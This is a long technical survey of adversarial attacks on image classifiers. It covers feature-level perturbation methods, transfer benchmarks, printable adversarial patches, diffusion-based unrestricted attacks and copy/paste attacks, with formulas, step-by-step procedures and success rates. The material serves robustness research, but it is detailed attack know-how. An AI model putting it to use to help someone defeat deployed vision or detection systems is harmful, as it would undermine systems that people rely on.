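Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source photograph $x$ and a "guide" photograph $x_g$ of something else. They alter the source until the network's activations for it resemble those for the guide:

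$$\min_{x'} \|f_k(x') - f_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

"Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations" describes an attack that slightly alters a source image to bring its activations at an internal layer close to those of a second image, the guide. The attack's objective does not include a class label. Most of the experiments targeted CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, at the last layer before the logits. The limit on each pixel's change, ε, was usually 10 brightness steps out of 255. In a test on 100 random pairs of source and guide images, the network never gave the altered image the source's class, and it gave the guide's class in 95 pairs. No trace of the guide was visible in the altered images.

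The match was much closer in late layers. At the last layer before the logits, the attack cut the distance to the guide's activations to 12% of its original value on average. At the second convolutional layer, with the same budget, it cut the distance only to 66%.

The attack by Sabour and colleagues also had a larger effect than a label attack on which units were active. Of the units active for either the source or the attacked image at the last layer before the logits, 12% were active for both under their attack, compared with 39% under the label attack of Szegedy and colleagues.

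Two further tests complicate the explanations in earlier sections. The first replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image. Attacks built on this approximation never reduced the distance between activations below 80% of its original value, so Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account does not explain this kind of attack well. The second test used networks with random weights. When those weights were orthonormal, the distance at the last layer again fell to 12%, so the attack doesn't need learned features. CaffeNet's input has about 38 values for every activation in that layer, which probably gives the attacker many ways to reach the target activations. This can't be the whole reason, though, because the attack came closer to its target at the third convolutional layer than at an earlier layer with fewer activations.

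The copied activations were specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

### Disrupting features without a guide

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a layer can maximise $\|f_k(x') - f_k(x)\|_2$, the distance between the layer's activations on the adversarial image and on the clean one. The NRDM attack does this, weighting all activations equally.

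Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, try to separate the activations that support the network's answer from the rest. At each position in a layer they take the clean image's average activation across channels, $C_k$. They assume that activations above this average support the current answer and those below it do not. The feature disruptive attack then maximises

$$\sum_k \Big[\log \big\|\{f_{k,j}(x') : f_{k,j}(x) < C_k\}\big\|_2 - \log \big\|\{f_{k,j}(x') : f_{k,j}(x) > C_k\}\big\|_2\Big]$$

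One attack lowers the strong activations and raises the weak ones. It sums its objective over every nonlinearity in the network, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a layer.

One motive for attacking internal layers is that label attacks can leave much of an image's original content in the network's deep activations. Ganeshan and colleagues used an optimiser to reconstruct pictures from these activations. The reconstruction from a PGD-attacked image looked much like the one from the clean image, even though the network had mislabelled the attacked image.

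They measured this with two ranks among the 1,000 ImageNet classes: the new label's rank before the attack and the old label's rank after it. The table gives averages for white-box attacks on ResNet-152 with a limit of 4/255 and five steps.

| Measure | PGD away from the predicted class | PGD towards the least likely class | Feature disruptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images whose label changed | 99.5% | 88.2% | 97.7% |
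| Earlier rank of the new label | 21 | 594 | 413 |
| Later rank of the old label | 247 | 90 | 380 |

PGD away from the predicted class changed slightly more labels, but often to similar ones. PGD towards the least likely class produced less similar labels but left the original label fairly high in the ranking. Only the feature disruptive attack both produced labels that had ranked low before the attack and pushed the original label well down the ranking.

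The difference matters most when another program uses the network's activations. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, then gave the images to a captioning system built by training that network further. The system's CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, was 103.2 on clean images, 48.0 after PGD, 4.9 after the feature disruptive attack and 2.8 on white noise.

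### Weighting features by importance

A strong activation does not necessarily support the correct class. Bright grass may strongly activate a grass feature in a photograph of a dog without affecting the score for "dog". Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, therefore weight each activation by its effect on the correct class's logit. Their attack, FIA, minimises

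$$L(x') = \sum_j \Delta_j\, f_{k,j}(x')$$

within an l-infinity budget. The weight $\Delta_j$ comes from the gradient of the correct logit with respect to activation $j$. A positive weight means that raising the activation would raise the logit.

The gradient for a single image is noisy, and much of the noise is peculiar to the source network. The attack averages it out in these steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the clean image, each with a random 30% of its pixels blanked out.
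2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct logit with respect to the activations at layer $k$.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and rescale the total to length 1, which gives the weights.
4. Keep the weights fixed and change the pixels in ten small steps to lower $L$.

If three copies give gradients of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for an ear feature, the average is 0.8. If they give 0.9, -0.8 and -0.1 for another feature, the average is zero, so the attack ignores that feature.

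Suppose a layer has three activations at one position in a picture of a dog, with the following made-up values.

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution to $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Wire mesh | 1 | -0.6 | -0.6 |
| Grass | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is 1.6 - 0.6 + 0 = 1.0. To lower it, the attack has to reduce the ear activation, which supports "dog", or increase the mesh activation, which counts against "dog". If it reduces the first by 1 and increases the second by 1, the loss becomes 0.8 × 1 - 0.6 × 2 = -0.4. Because the weights are proportional to the gradient, lowering $L$ also lowers the logit for "dog", to a first approximation.

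The older objectives do worse here. Changing ears and mesh by 1 each moves the activations a distance of 1.41, while changing grass by 2 moves them a distance of 2. NRDM would therefore change grass, which doesn't affect the logit. The average activation is 3, so the feature disruptive attack would lower grass and raise ears and mesh. Raising those two by 1 each increases the weighted sum by 0.2, which helps the correct class.

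An attacker can't set activations directly. Changing a pixel usually alters many of them at once, so the attacker accepts some unhelpful changes to get larger helpful ones.

### Attribution instead of a gradient

Gradients can badly underestimate a feature's importance. Suppose a feature adds its activation to the correct logit, but only up to a maximum of 1. If the activation is 3, a small change to it doesn't affect the logit, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the feature would lower the logit by 1.

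Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, deal with this by fading the picture in from black. They compute the gradient at $n = 30$ evenly spaced brightness levels, average it, and multiply by the total change in the activation. With $x_m$ for the picture at level $m$, $F$ for the network's output and $f_{k,j}(0)$ for the activation on a black image, the attribution of activation $j$ is

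$$A_j \approx \big(f_{k,j}(x) - f_{k,j}(0)\big)\,\cdot\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial f_{k,j}}(x_m)$$

If the activation in the example rises evenly from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 afterwards. The average gradient is 1/3, so the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is what the feature contributes.

The formula is an approximation, because an exact version would need a separate gradient for every activation, nearly a million at each brightness level. It assumes that the gradients from the layers below $k$ are uncorrelated with those from the layers above along the fade.

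The NAA attack minimises the sum of the attributions. At each step, it recalculates the activations for the attacked image but keeps the averaged gradients fixed. This suppresses features with positive weights and strengthens those with negative weights. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tried weighting the two groups unequally and emphasising large or small attributions, but attacks using the plain sum transferred best.

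With the plain sum, NAA is almost the same attack as FIA. The activations on a black image are constant, so subtracting them doesn't change which image minimises the loss. Both attacks therefore minimise a weighted sum of activations. The main difference is that FIA computes the weights from randomly masked copies of the image, while NAA uses darkened copies.

### Transfer rates then and now

Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran these attacks with Inception v3 as the source, a limit of 16/255 and ten steps. The table shows how often the images fooled four other networks. The momentum attack is an ordinary label attack that carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step. All the feature attacks used the same optimiser. The last column gives results for a version of Inception v3 trained on adversarial images from several networks.

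| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 41.1% | 39.9% | 32.7% | 16.0% |
| NRDM | 61.3% | 53.9% | 50.8% | 9.8% |
| Feature disruptive | 42.9% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 8.9% |
| FIA | 83.2% | 79.1% | 71.6% | 36.1% |
| NAA | 85.0% | 82.4% | 77.1% | 50.5% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and two of the comparisons may be unfair. The feature disruptive attack was designed to act on every layer, but Wang, Guo and colleagues had limited it to a single layer in their own comparison and got nearly the same results as those in the table. The table's low scores for the attack therefore probably come from this single-layer version.

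NAA's large lead in the last column also shrank, from 14.4 percentage points to 6.6, when Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the same source, targets and budget in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*. Against adversarially trained networks, they followed the recommendation of FIA's inventors and blanked out 10% of the pixels in FIA's copies instead of 30%. FIA was slightly ahead on Inception v4 in their test.

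The SAFER attack keeps FIA's loss but changes how the copies of the image are made. It replaces some blocks of the image with blocks from an image of another class, then mixes the result's frequency spectrum with a rotated version. This disturbs fine textures as well as visible content, so the averaged weights should favour features that remain after both kinds of change. Using adversarial images made on Inception v3, SAFER fooled ResNet-152 on 78.6% of images, against 74.7% for NAA. On DeiT-B, a vision transformer, it reached 43.8%, against 39.4% for NAA and 13.0% for the momentum attack.

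In the widest re-test, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred transfer attacks. Most used the same source model (ResNet-50), the same 1,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps. The table shows the momentum attack, three feature attacks and the two strongest attacks from other families.

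| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT (vision transformer) | Swin (vision transformer) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| FIA | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% | 41.1% |
| P2FA | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% | 83.2% | 43.9% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% | 44.6% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

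BFA and P2FA were the strongest of the attacks that change the loss, a group that includes the interaction-penalty attack from the previous section. BFA updates FIA's weights using images from partway through an attack, to separate features specific to the source network from those that other networks are likely to share. P2FA changes the activations directly, several times, and then searches for pixels that produce the changed activations.

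FIA, by contrast, was barely better than momentum on Inception v3 and slightly worse on ViT. The paper that introduced FIA had reported 85.3%, against 57.2% for momentum, when attacking Inception v3 from ResNet-152. The rates aren't comparable because the source networks differ, but an advantage that almost disappears with a related source network isn't dependable. The choice of layer or implementation details may also have contributed to the difference.

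The two strongest attacks, MEF and OPS, do not aim at an internal layer. MEF looks for images whose neighbours also fool the source network, and OPS averages over many random changes to the image and to the source network's behaviour. Both beat BFA on every network in the table. However, some attacks use more computation than others over the same ten steps, because they compute many gradients per step. The benchmark also leaves out combinations of attacks from different families, which an attacker could use. In Wang, Guo and colleagues' tests, adding input transformations raised FIA's success rate against ResNet-152 from 64.9% to 74.4%, with Inception v3 as the source network.

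In the last column, even the weakest attacks in the benchmark score about 40% on the adversarially trained network, so most of that 40% is probably the network's ordinary error on ImageNet pictures. BFA scores only about five percentage points above that.

Vision transformers offer other internal targets. Each attention block computes a query, a key and a value vector for every patch, and uses them to decide how much information the patch takes from each of the others. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes an attack that can aim at any of these three vectors or at the block's output. It uses features from transformers trained without labels, so the features are not tied to one list of classes. According to Wang, Ge and colleagues, an attack that trains a generator on features from two such transformers had balanced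 success across convolutional networks, transformers and defences.

### Why middle layers often transfer best

FIA and NAA both used Mixed_5b, a layer about midway through Inception v3. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that attacks on deeper layers worked best against the source network, while attacks on middle layers transferred best to other networks. They suggest that shallow features have little influence on the output and that deep ones are too specific to the source network.

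The FIA formula suggests another reason to target a middle layer. At the last layer before the logits, the weights are the correct class's weight vector, whichever pixels are blanked out. Minimising $L$ then means lowering the correct logit, which is an ordinary label attack and tends to overfit the source model. If "layer $k$" is the image itself, the best solution is one gradient-sign step using an averaged gradient. This treats the whole network as a fixed linear function, which becomes inaccurate as the image changes. A middle layer is a compromise, because the attack computes the layers up to $k$ exactly and replaces only the later ones with fixed weights. If networks also arrange their middle-layer features in similar ways, as the geometric account of transfer requires, those weights should remain useful on another network.

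The best layer to attack depends on the target network. In Luo and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, success against adversarially trained networks peaked at layer Conv4a and then declined slightly, while success against ordinary networks kept rising past that layer. Both fell sharply beyond Mixed_6a. Wang, Guo and colleagues shortlisted a few middle layers for each source network and chose the one with the highest measured success. A real attacker can't test layers on an unseen target, so they might choose a worse one.

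### Which channels carry an attack?

In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) report experiments that do not fit well with the suggestion that shallow features have little influence. They ran a clean image and its attacked version through a network's first convolutional layer. They then replaced a few channels of the clean activations with the attacked ones and ran the result through the rest of the network. A channel is the output of one filter, so this shows how much of the damage passes through each filter.

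The main network was a ResNet-20 with 16 first-layer channels, trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Replacing one channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Replacing most of the 560 possible sets of three channels had little effect, but the worst sets lowered accuracy by up to 98 points. In a larger network trained on ten ImageNet classes, replacing some sets of four channels out of 32 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. A network that only distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s was much less sensitive, and its accuracy dropped seriously only when almost half its channels were replaced.

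Simply adding up the channels' separate effects could produce the jump from 19 to 98 points, even though it looks like strong cooperation between channels. For example, if the correct class's score leads by 2.5 and each bad channel lowers that lead by 1, it takes three bad channels to change the classifier's answer.

Coppola and Lee also tried two very different attacks on the ResNet-20, one of which uses only the network's outputs. Both spread their effect over more channels than the first attack, and accuracy collapsed only after nearly all the channels were replaced. But the sets of channels that moved the logits most were largely the same for all three attacks, so the weak points seem to depend more on the network than on the attack.

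Channels whose filters had larger weights tended to do more damage. Large weights amplify any change to the image, so these channels may just carry larger signals of every kind, including the ordinary signal, rather than represent unusually fragile features. Replacing the same channels with activations from a randomly perturbed image, scaled to give an equally large change in each channel, would help show whether amplification or fragile features explain the damage.

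## How are visible adversarial features made with image generators?

A feature-level attack adds or alters something in the picture that a person can see and describe. The attacker doesn't have to keep every pixel close to its original value, but usually accepts another limit, such as a cap on how much of the picture can change. Attacks on internal layers, by contrast, make faint pixel changes, so a person looking at the attacked picture can't tell which features the network has confused.

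### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small image region that causes a misclassification when placed in many different pictures. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised such patches for a chosen target class $y_{\text{targ}}$. Write $A(p, x, l, t)$ for the picture that results from pasting patch $p$ into photograph $x$ at position $l$, after a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size. The best patch maximises the target's average log-probability over random photographs, positions and transformations:

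$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(y_{\text{targ}} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The attacker repeatedly picks a photograph, a position and a transformation at random, pastes in the patch and adjusts its pixels with a small gradient step. A change that helps against only one background or at one angle tends to cancel out over many repetitions. The remaining pattern works in most scenes, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance.

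Brown and colleagues trained one patch against five convolutional networks at once, including ResNet-50 and VGG-16. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed "toaster" sticker beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers also tested patches digitally at several sizes, using 400 random images per size. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the optimised patches. The patch transferred less well to a commercial phone app, where it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

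One explanation for why adversarial patches work is that ImageNet pictures often contain several objects but have only one label, so a network learns to pick out the most prominent object. An optimised patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object.

### Letting a generator draw the feature

Patches optimised pixel by pixel are visible but hard to describe, because they tend to be busy textures without coherent objects. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues therefore optimised the internal state of an image generator instead of individual pixels. They used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. Its generator turns random numbers and a class into a picture, and its discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones.

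The attacker keeps the weights of the generator and the classifier fixed and learns a change $\delta$ to the activations of one generator layer. The remaining layers turn the altered activations into shapes and textures. Casper and colleagues tried three ways of getting the result into a picture:

- For a patch attack, the generator draws a square, which the attacker pastes into a photograph.
- For a region attack, the attacker starts from a generated picture and replaces a square block of the layer's activations, across all channels, at a fixed position. The feature then blends into its surroundings.
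- For a generalised patch, the attacker compares a region attack with the original generated picture, smooths the differences and cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most. The cut-out can have any shape and can go into any picture.

They also tried changing a quarter of the channels across the whole picture, which altered its textures. These changes were hard to make universal, so they settled for ones that worked on generated pictures of a single class.

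### The loss and its disguise terms

All the attacks minimise a targeted loss plus a penalty, averaged over source pictures, transformations and, for the two kinds of patch, positions. With $a = A(x, \delta, t, l)$ for the attacked picture and $C$ for the classifier under attack, the objective is

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[L_{\text{CE}}(C(a), y_{\text{targ}}) + L_{\text{reg}}(a)\big]$$

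$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(a) + \lambda_2 L_D(P(a)) + \lambda_3 H(C'(P(a))) - \lambda_4 L_{\text{CE}}(C'(P(a)), y_{\text{targ}})$$

Here $P(a)$ is the patch alone, resized to fill a whole picture; $C'$ is a second classifier; and the λs weight the terms.

| Term | What it measures | Effect of minimising the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{CE}}(C(a), y_{\text{targ}})$ | How unlikely the classifier finds the target class | The picture moves towards the target class |
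| TV, total variation | Differences between neighbouring pixels | The feature becomes smooth |
| $L_D$ | How fake the discriminator finds the patch | The patch looks realistic |
| $H$, entropy | How undecided the second classifier is about the patch | The patch looks like one particular class |
| $-L_{\text{CE}}(C'(P(a)), y_{\text{targ}})$ | How strongly the patch alone resembles the target | The patch looks like something else |

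Suppose the target class is "pufferfish". If the second classifier, shown only the patch, assigns "pufferfish" a probability of 50%, the cross-entropy is 0.69. At 1%, the cross-entropy is 4.61, which makes the total loss $3.9\lambda_4$ lower. No term in the loss specifies which class the patch should resemble instead, so the optimisation determines it.

The classifier has to assign the target class to the whole picture but not to the patch alone. This is possible because the patch is small and surrounded by other objects in the whole picture, but fills the frame when it is classified alone. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane at full size, but its colours and patterning also resembled a pufferfish. Casper and colleagues suggest that shrinking the patch may hide the crane's fine details and make the pufferfish colours more prominent. They add that a patch is arguably not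 adversarial to the extent that people can see the target class in it.

### Tests on ResNet-50

In the main tests, Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using patches covering 1/16 of the image. For each of seven methods, they chose target classes at random and made patches until 250 were disguised, meaning that the network did not classify the patch alone as the target class. They then pasted each patch into 100 source images and averaged the network's confidence in the target class.

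One method used the generator and every term of the loss. Three more each left out one disguise term (the discriminator, the entropy or the cross-entropy for the patch alone), and a fifth kept the generator but left out all three. The sixth kept the disguise terms but optimised pixels directly instead of using the generator. The seventh used neither the generator nor the disguise terms, which makes it essentially Brown and colleagues' method.

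The seventh method was the least effective at fooling the network and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. However, the comparison may understate its ability to fool the network. Pixel patches that strongly resemble the target to the network fail the disguise test, so the test may have removed the most powerful ones.

The researchers measured how confidently an Inception v3 network classified each patch as its disguise class, as a stand-in for human judgements of realism. The full method and the version without the discriminator term scored highest, so the discriminator seems to have added little.

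Natural pictures of the target class, shrunk and used as patches, gave a mean confidence in that class of only 0.0024, and patches cut from the centre of such pictures gave 0.0018. An even guess among 1,000 classes would be 0.001, so adding an ordinary picture of the target object hardly affects the network. However, these pictures were chosen at random, while each adversarial patch came from a long search, so the baseline does not show how much the most damaging natural picture could affect the network.

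For a physical test, Casper and colleagues made another 100 disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest mean confidence and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a pair of sunglasses. The mean target confidence over the 90 photographs was 0.312, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The standard deviation was 0.318, about as large as the mean, which suggests that many photographs scored close to zero while others scored very high. A typical patch would probably do worse, since these ten were the best of the 100.

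Patches trained on a mixed group of networks, including a vision transformer, sometimes transferred to a ResNet-50 outside the group. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1.

The patches can also reveal what a network associates with a class. Those aimed at "barbershop" contained barber-pole stripes, and those aimed at "bikini" contained a particular type of skin, an undesirable association. But a patch may work through a hidden pattern rather than the feature people notice. Casper and colleagues therefore tested their interpretations by pasting natural objects into images, such as a traffic light into a picture of a bee.

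Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this use more systematically in a later benchmark, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They implanted 12 known faults in a ResNet-50, such as labelling any picture that contains a certain smiley emoji as "bullfrog", and measured how well seven feature-synthesis methods helped people identify the triggers. Feature-level attacks did best on average, although all the methods left much room for improvement. The paper also introduced a version of these attacks that retrains the generator to produce many different patches instead of one. Implanted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so flaws that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

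### Editing a photograph with a diffusion model

Most recent attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise. Many work on a latent, a compressed version of the picture that a decoder turns back into pixels. These attacks are unrestricted, meaning they have no pixel-norm limit but require that people still see the original class.

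Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, start from a photograph and proceed as follows:

1. Compress the photograph into a latent and run 20 of the model's 50 steps in the noising direction.
2. Add a learned change to the coarse, low-frequency part of the latent, leaving fine detail alone.
3. Remove the noise and decode the result into a picture.
4. Compute the classifier's loss for the correct class and subtract a penalty for perceptual distance, which compares the two pictures through a network's features.
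5. Use the gradient to improve the change, and repeat for 20 rounds.

The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which normally means storing the intermediate results of each one. Pan and colleagues made the steps exactly reversible, so the computer can reconstruct those results when needed. This cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

In *TRAIL*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change the diffusion model's weights instead of the latent. For each photograph, they update the weights 100 times to lower a weighted sum of an attack loss and the squared pixel difference from the original. They then add a little noise to the photograph and let the adapted model remove it, with further guidance from the classifier's gradient.

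Diffusion models can also generate adversarial patches. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several such attacks on object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. One attack optimises the diffusion model's latent over random transformations so that the patch still works after printing, much as Brown and colleagues optimised pixels.

### Generating a new picture

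An attacker does not need an original photograph. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, generate pictures that mix in features of the wrong class. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the current picture, and a text prompt changes that prediction. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the prediction without a prompt, $v_y$ the change from a prompt naming the true class, such as "burger", and $v_{\text{both}}$ the change from a prompt naming both classes, such as "banana and burger". The attack uses

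$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_0 + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\rho\, v_{\text{both}}$$

where $\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of the prompts. Collins and colleagues set the mixing weight $\mu$ to 0.2, so that the picture should still look mainly like a burger. They also add the classifier's gradient towards "banana", computed from the average logits of several transformed copies. Faint perturbations tend not to survive cropping and rotation, so this favours visible features.

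Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, aim to preserve the identity of one particular object, such as a certain corgi, while its pose, viewpoint and background vary. They sample from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x)\, p_{\text{dis}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{vic}}(x) \propto e^{-c f(x,\, y_{\text{targ}})}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's loss for the target class, so $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high for pictures that the classifier assigns to the target. The other factor, $p_{\text{dis}}$, is high for pictures that show the right object. To obtain $p_{\text{dis}}$, the researchers took five or six photographs of each of 26 objects, generated 30 more pictures per object and fine-tuned a diffusion model on the whole set.

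An earlier version of the attack centred $p_{\text{dis}}$ on a single photograph. Suppose it gives a front view of the dog a weight of 0.99 and a rear view 0.01, and the classifier's probability for the target is 0.001 for the front and 0.2 for the rear. With $c = 1$, the products of weight and probability are 0.00099 and 0.002, so about two thirds of the samples are rear views. The concept distribution gives the attacker more views of the same dog to choose from. If it weights both views equally, the share of rear views rises to 99.5%.

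Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues generated ten candidate images for each combination of object and target class and kept the best. ResNet-50 ranked the target class first for 97.8% of the combinations, compared with 59.2% for the single-photograph version.

The table compares the four attacks, all with ResNet-50 as the source network. The concept-based attack is targeted, and its transfer to another network counts as a success if the target is among that network's top five classes. For the other three attacks, any wrong label counts as a success.

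| Attack | What preserves the original class | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDATA | Penalty on perceptual distance | 97.7% | 62.7% |
| TRAIL | Penalty on pixel distance | 99.0% | 75.1% |
| NatADiff, with a similar wrong class | Prompt naming the true class | 99.3% | 64.3% |
| Concept-based | Model fine-tuned on the object | 97.8% | 6.1% |

The transfer figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because each group tested different networks. All three groups also tested DiffAttack, an earlier attack that edits a photograph's latent. Its average untargeted success rate on other networks was 60.9% in Pan and colleagues' test, 67.3% in Xue and colleagues' and 41.6% in Collins and colleagues'.

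Another reason for caution about NatADiff's figure is that many of the generated pictures may have been poor examples of their class before any attack. Collins and colleagues also tested an older method that steers generation with the classifier's gradient alone, and found that it barely changes the picture. With ResNet-50 as the source and random target classes, each of the other networks still misclassified 26% to 35% of this older method's pictures, while ordinary PGD perturbations rarely transferred. Unattacked pictures from the same generator would be a fairer baseline than the real photographs used in the comparison.

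### Attack strength, realism and disguise

These three aims conflict because visible features of the wrong class can persuade people as well as the network. If an attacker adds enough banana features to an image of a burger, "banana" becomes a reasonable label. A patch can also be realistic without being disguised. For example, a photograph of a toaster is realistic, but it does not disguise an attack aimed at "toaster". Casper and colleagues found that pursuing several aims at once made attacks weaker and slower to produce, with more failures to screen out.

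In Pan and colleagues' ablation, restricting changes to low frequencies improved appearance but not transfer, although they argue that it improves both. Without the reversible steps, the restriction reduced perceptual distance from 0.162 to 0.143, but average transfer fell from 67.1% to 64.4%. In TRAIL, adding more noise before the adapted model removes it raised the success rate but made the picture less like the original.

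When several candidates in the concept-based attack rank the target class equally high, the attacker can keep the one with the lowest target probability (cautious selection) or the highest (aggressive selection). Aggressive selection raised top-five transfer to DenseNet-161 from 3.9% to 11.5%, but lowered the similarity score in a user study from 0.97 to 0.88.

An attacker who can query the target network has a better trade-off. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the network's output probabilities, not its gradients, to estimate a useful change to the latent. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. The table gives averages over eleven networks, five of them convolutional.

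| Attack | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack tested | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Up to 720 queries per image | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| The same, steered towards the runner-up class | 6.1% | 67.4 |

The transfer attack had a harder task because it never queried the target networks. Steering towards the runner-up class halved the remaining accuracy, but Chen and colleagues warn that strong steering can introduce visible features of that class. They also searched for a small change to the text prompt's encoding. When the latent search used half the query budget, adding this search reduced accuracy from 21.3% to 15.4% and raised FID only from 59.4 to 60.1. Spending the extra queries on the latent instead worked better for this attack, reducing accuracy to 12.1%.

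An attack can succeed more often because its images are poor. When Collins and colleagues used ViT-H, a large vision transformer, as the source model and targeted random classes, average success was 73.2%, compared with 69.7% for similar classes. But FID was also worse, at 88.0 compared with 53.9, and the researchers attribute the extra success to visible artefacts. FID can miss the opposite problem, a realistic picture that no longer shows its original class.

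## Can ordinary photographs be combined to fool a classifier?

An attacker doesn't always need an image generator, because a copy/paste attack combines two natural photographs. Photographs picked at random rarely fool the network, so the attacker needs to know something about which features the network uses for which class. The attack then tests a prediction:

1. Find a feature that raises the score of the target class.
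2. Find an object from another class that activates the same feature.
3. Paste a photograph of that object into a picture of the source class, which is the class the network gave correctly before.
4. Check whether the network switches to the target class.

Suppose a neuron just before the logits has a weight of 0.5 for the target class and -0.1 for the source class. An object that raises this neuron's activation by 4 raises the target logit relative to the source logit by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If the source logit was ahead by 2, the label changes. A real object also changes the activations of many other neurons, so this calculation can easily predict the wrong label. This is why researchers have used copy/paste attacks mainly to test whether they understand a network.

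### Maps of a network's activations

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the features of InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million ImageNet training images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the activations in each cell. For each cell, they then generated an image that would produce roughly the average activations. They also estimated how much each cell raised each class's logit by multiplying the activations by the logit's gradient.

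To compare two classes, the researchers sorted these pictures by how much more they supported one class than the other. One picture that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label became "great white shark". With a larger ball, it became "baseball".

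Comparing frying pans with woks suggested a different kind of mistake. Noodles made the network more likely to label an image "wok", probably because the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. Here the network had learned a real correlation in the training data, whereas the baseball attack worked because one detector responded to two things that look alike.

For each comparison, the researchers tried ten patches on 1,000 training pictures of the source class. The label changed to the target in about two in five pictures, or one in two when they used the best corner and size for each picture. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports success rates of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for attacks on shared detectors. Carter and colleagues also tested patches of random noise, to check that the photographs weren't working just by hiding part of the original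 object.

An attacker can target these attacks by choosing which two classes to compare, but not every comparison reveals something to exploit. The map shows only activations from the sampled pictures. It has no entry for a whale with a baseball, so a person has to guess how the classifier will respond to the combination.

### Descriptions of single neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for mistakes one neuron at a time. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they marked the pixels $M$ where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared them with the pixels $C$ that people had labelled with a concept such as "water":

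$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

This ratio is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A search joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT to raise the ratio. At each step it kept the ten best formulas and added one concept to each, up to ten concepts. One neuron's single-concept label was "bullring", with a ratio of 0.05. A longer formula that included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields raised the ratio to 0.17.

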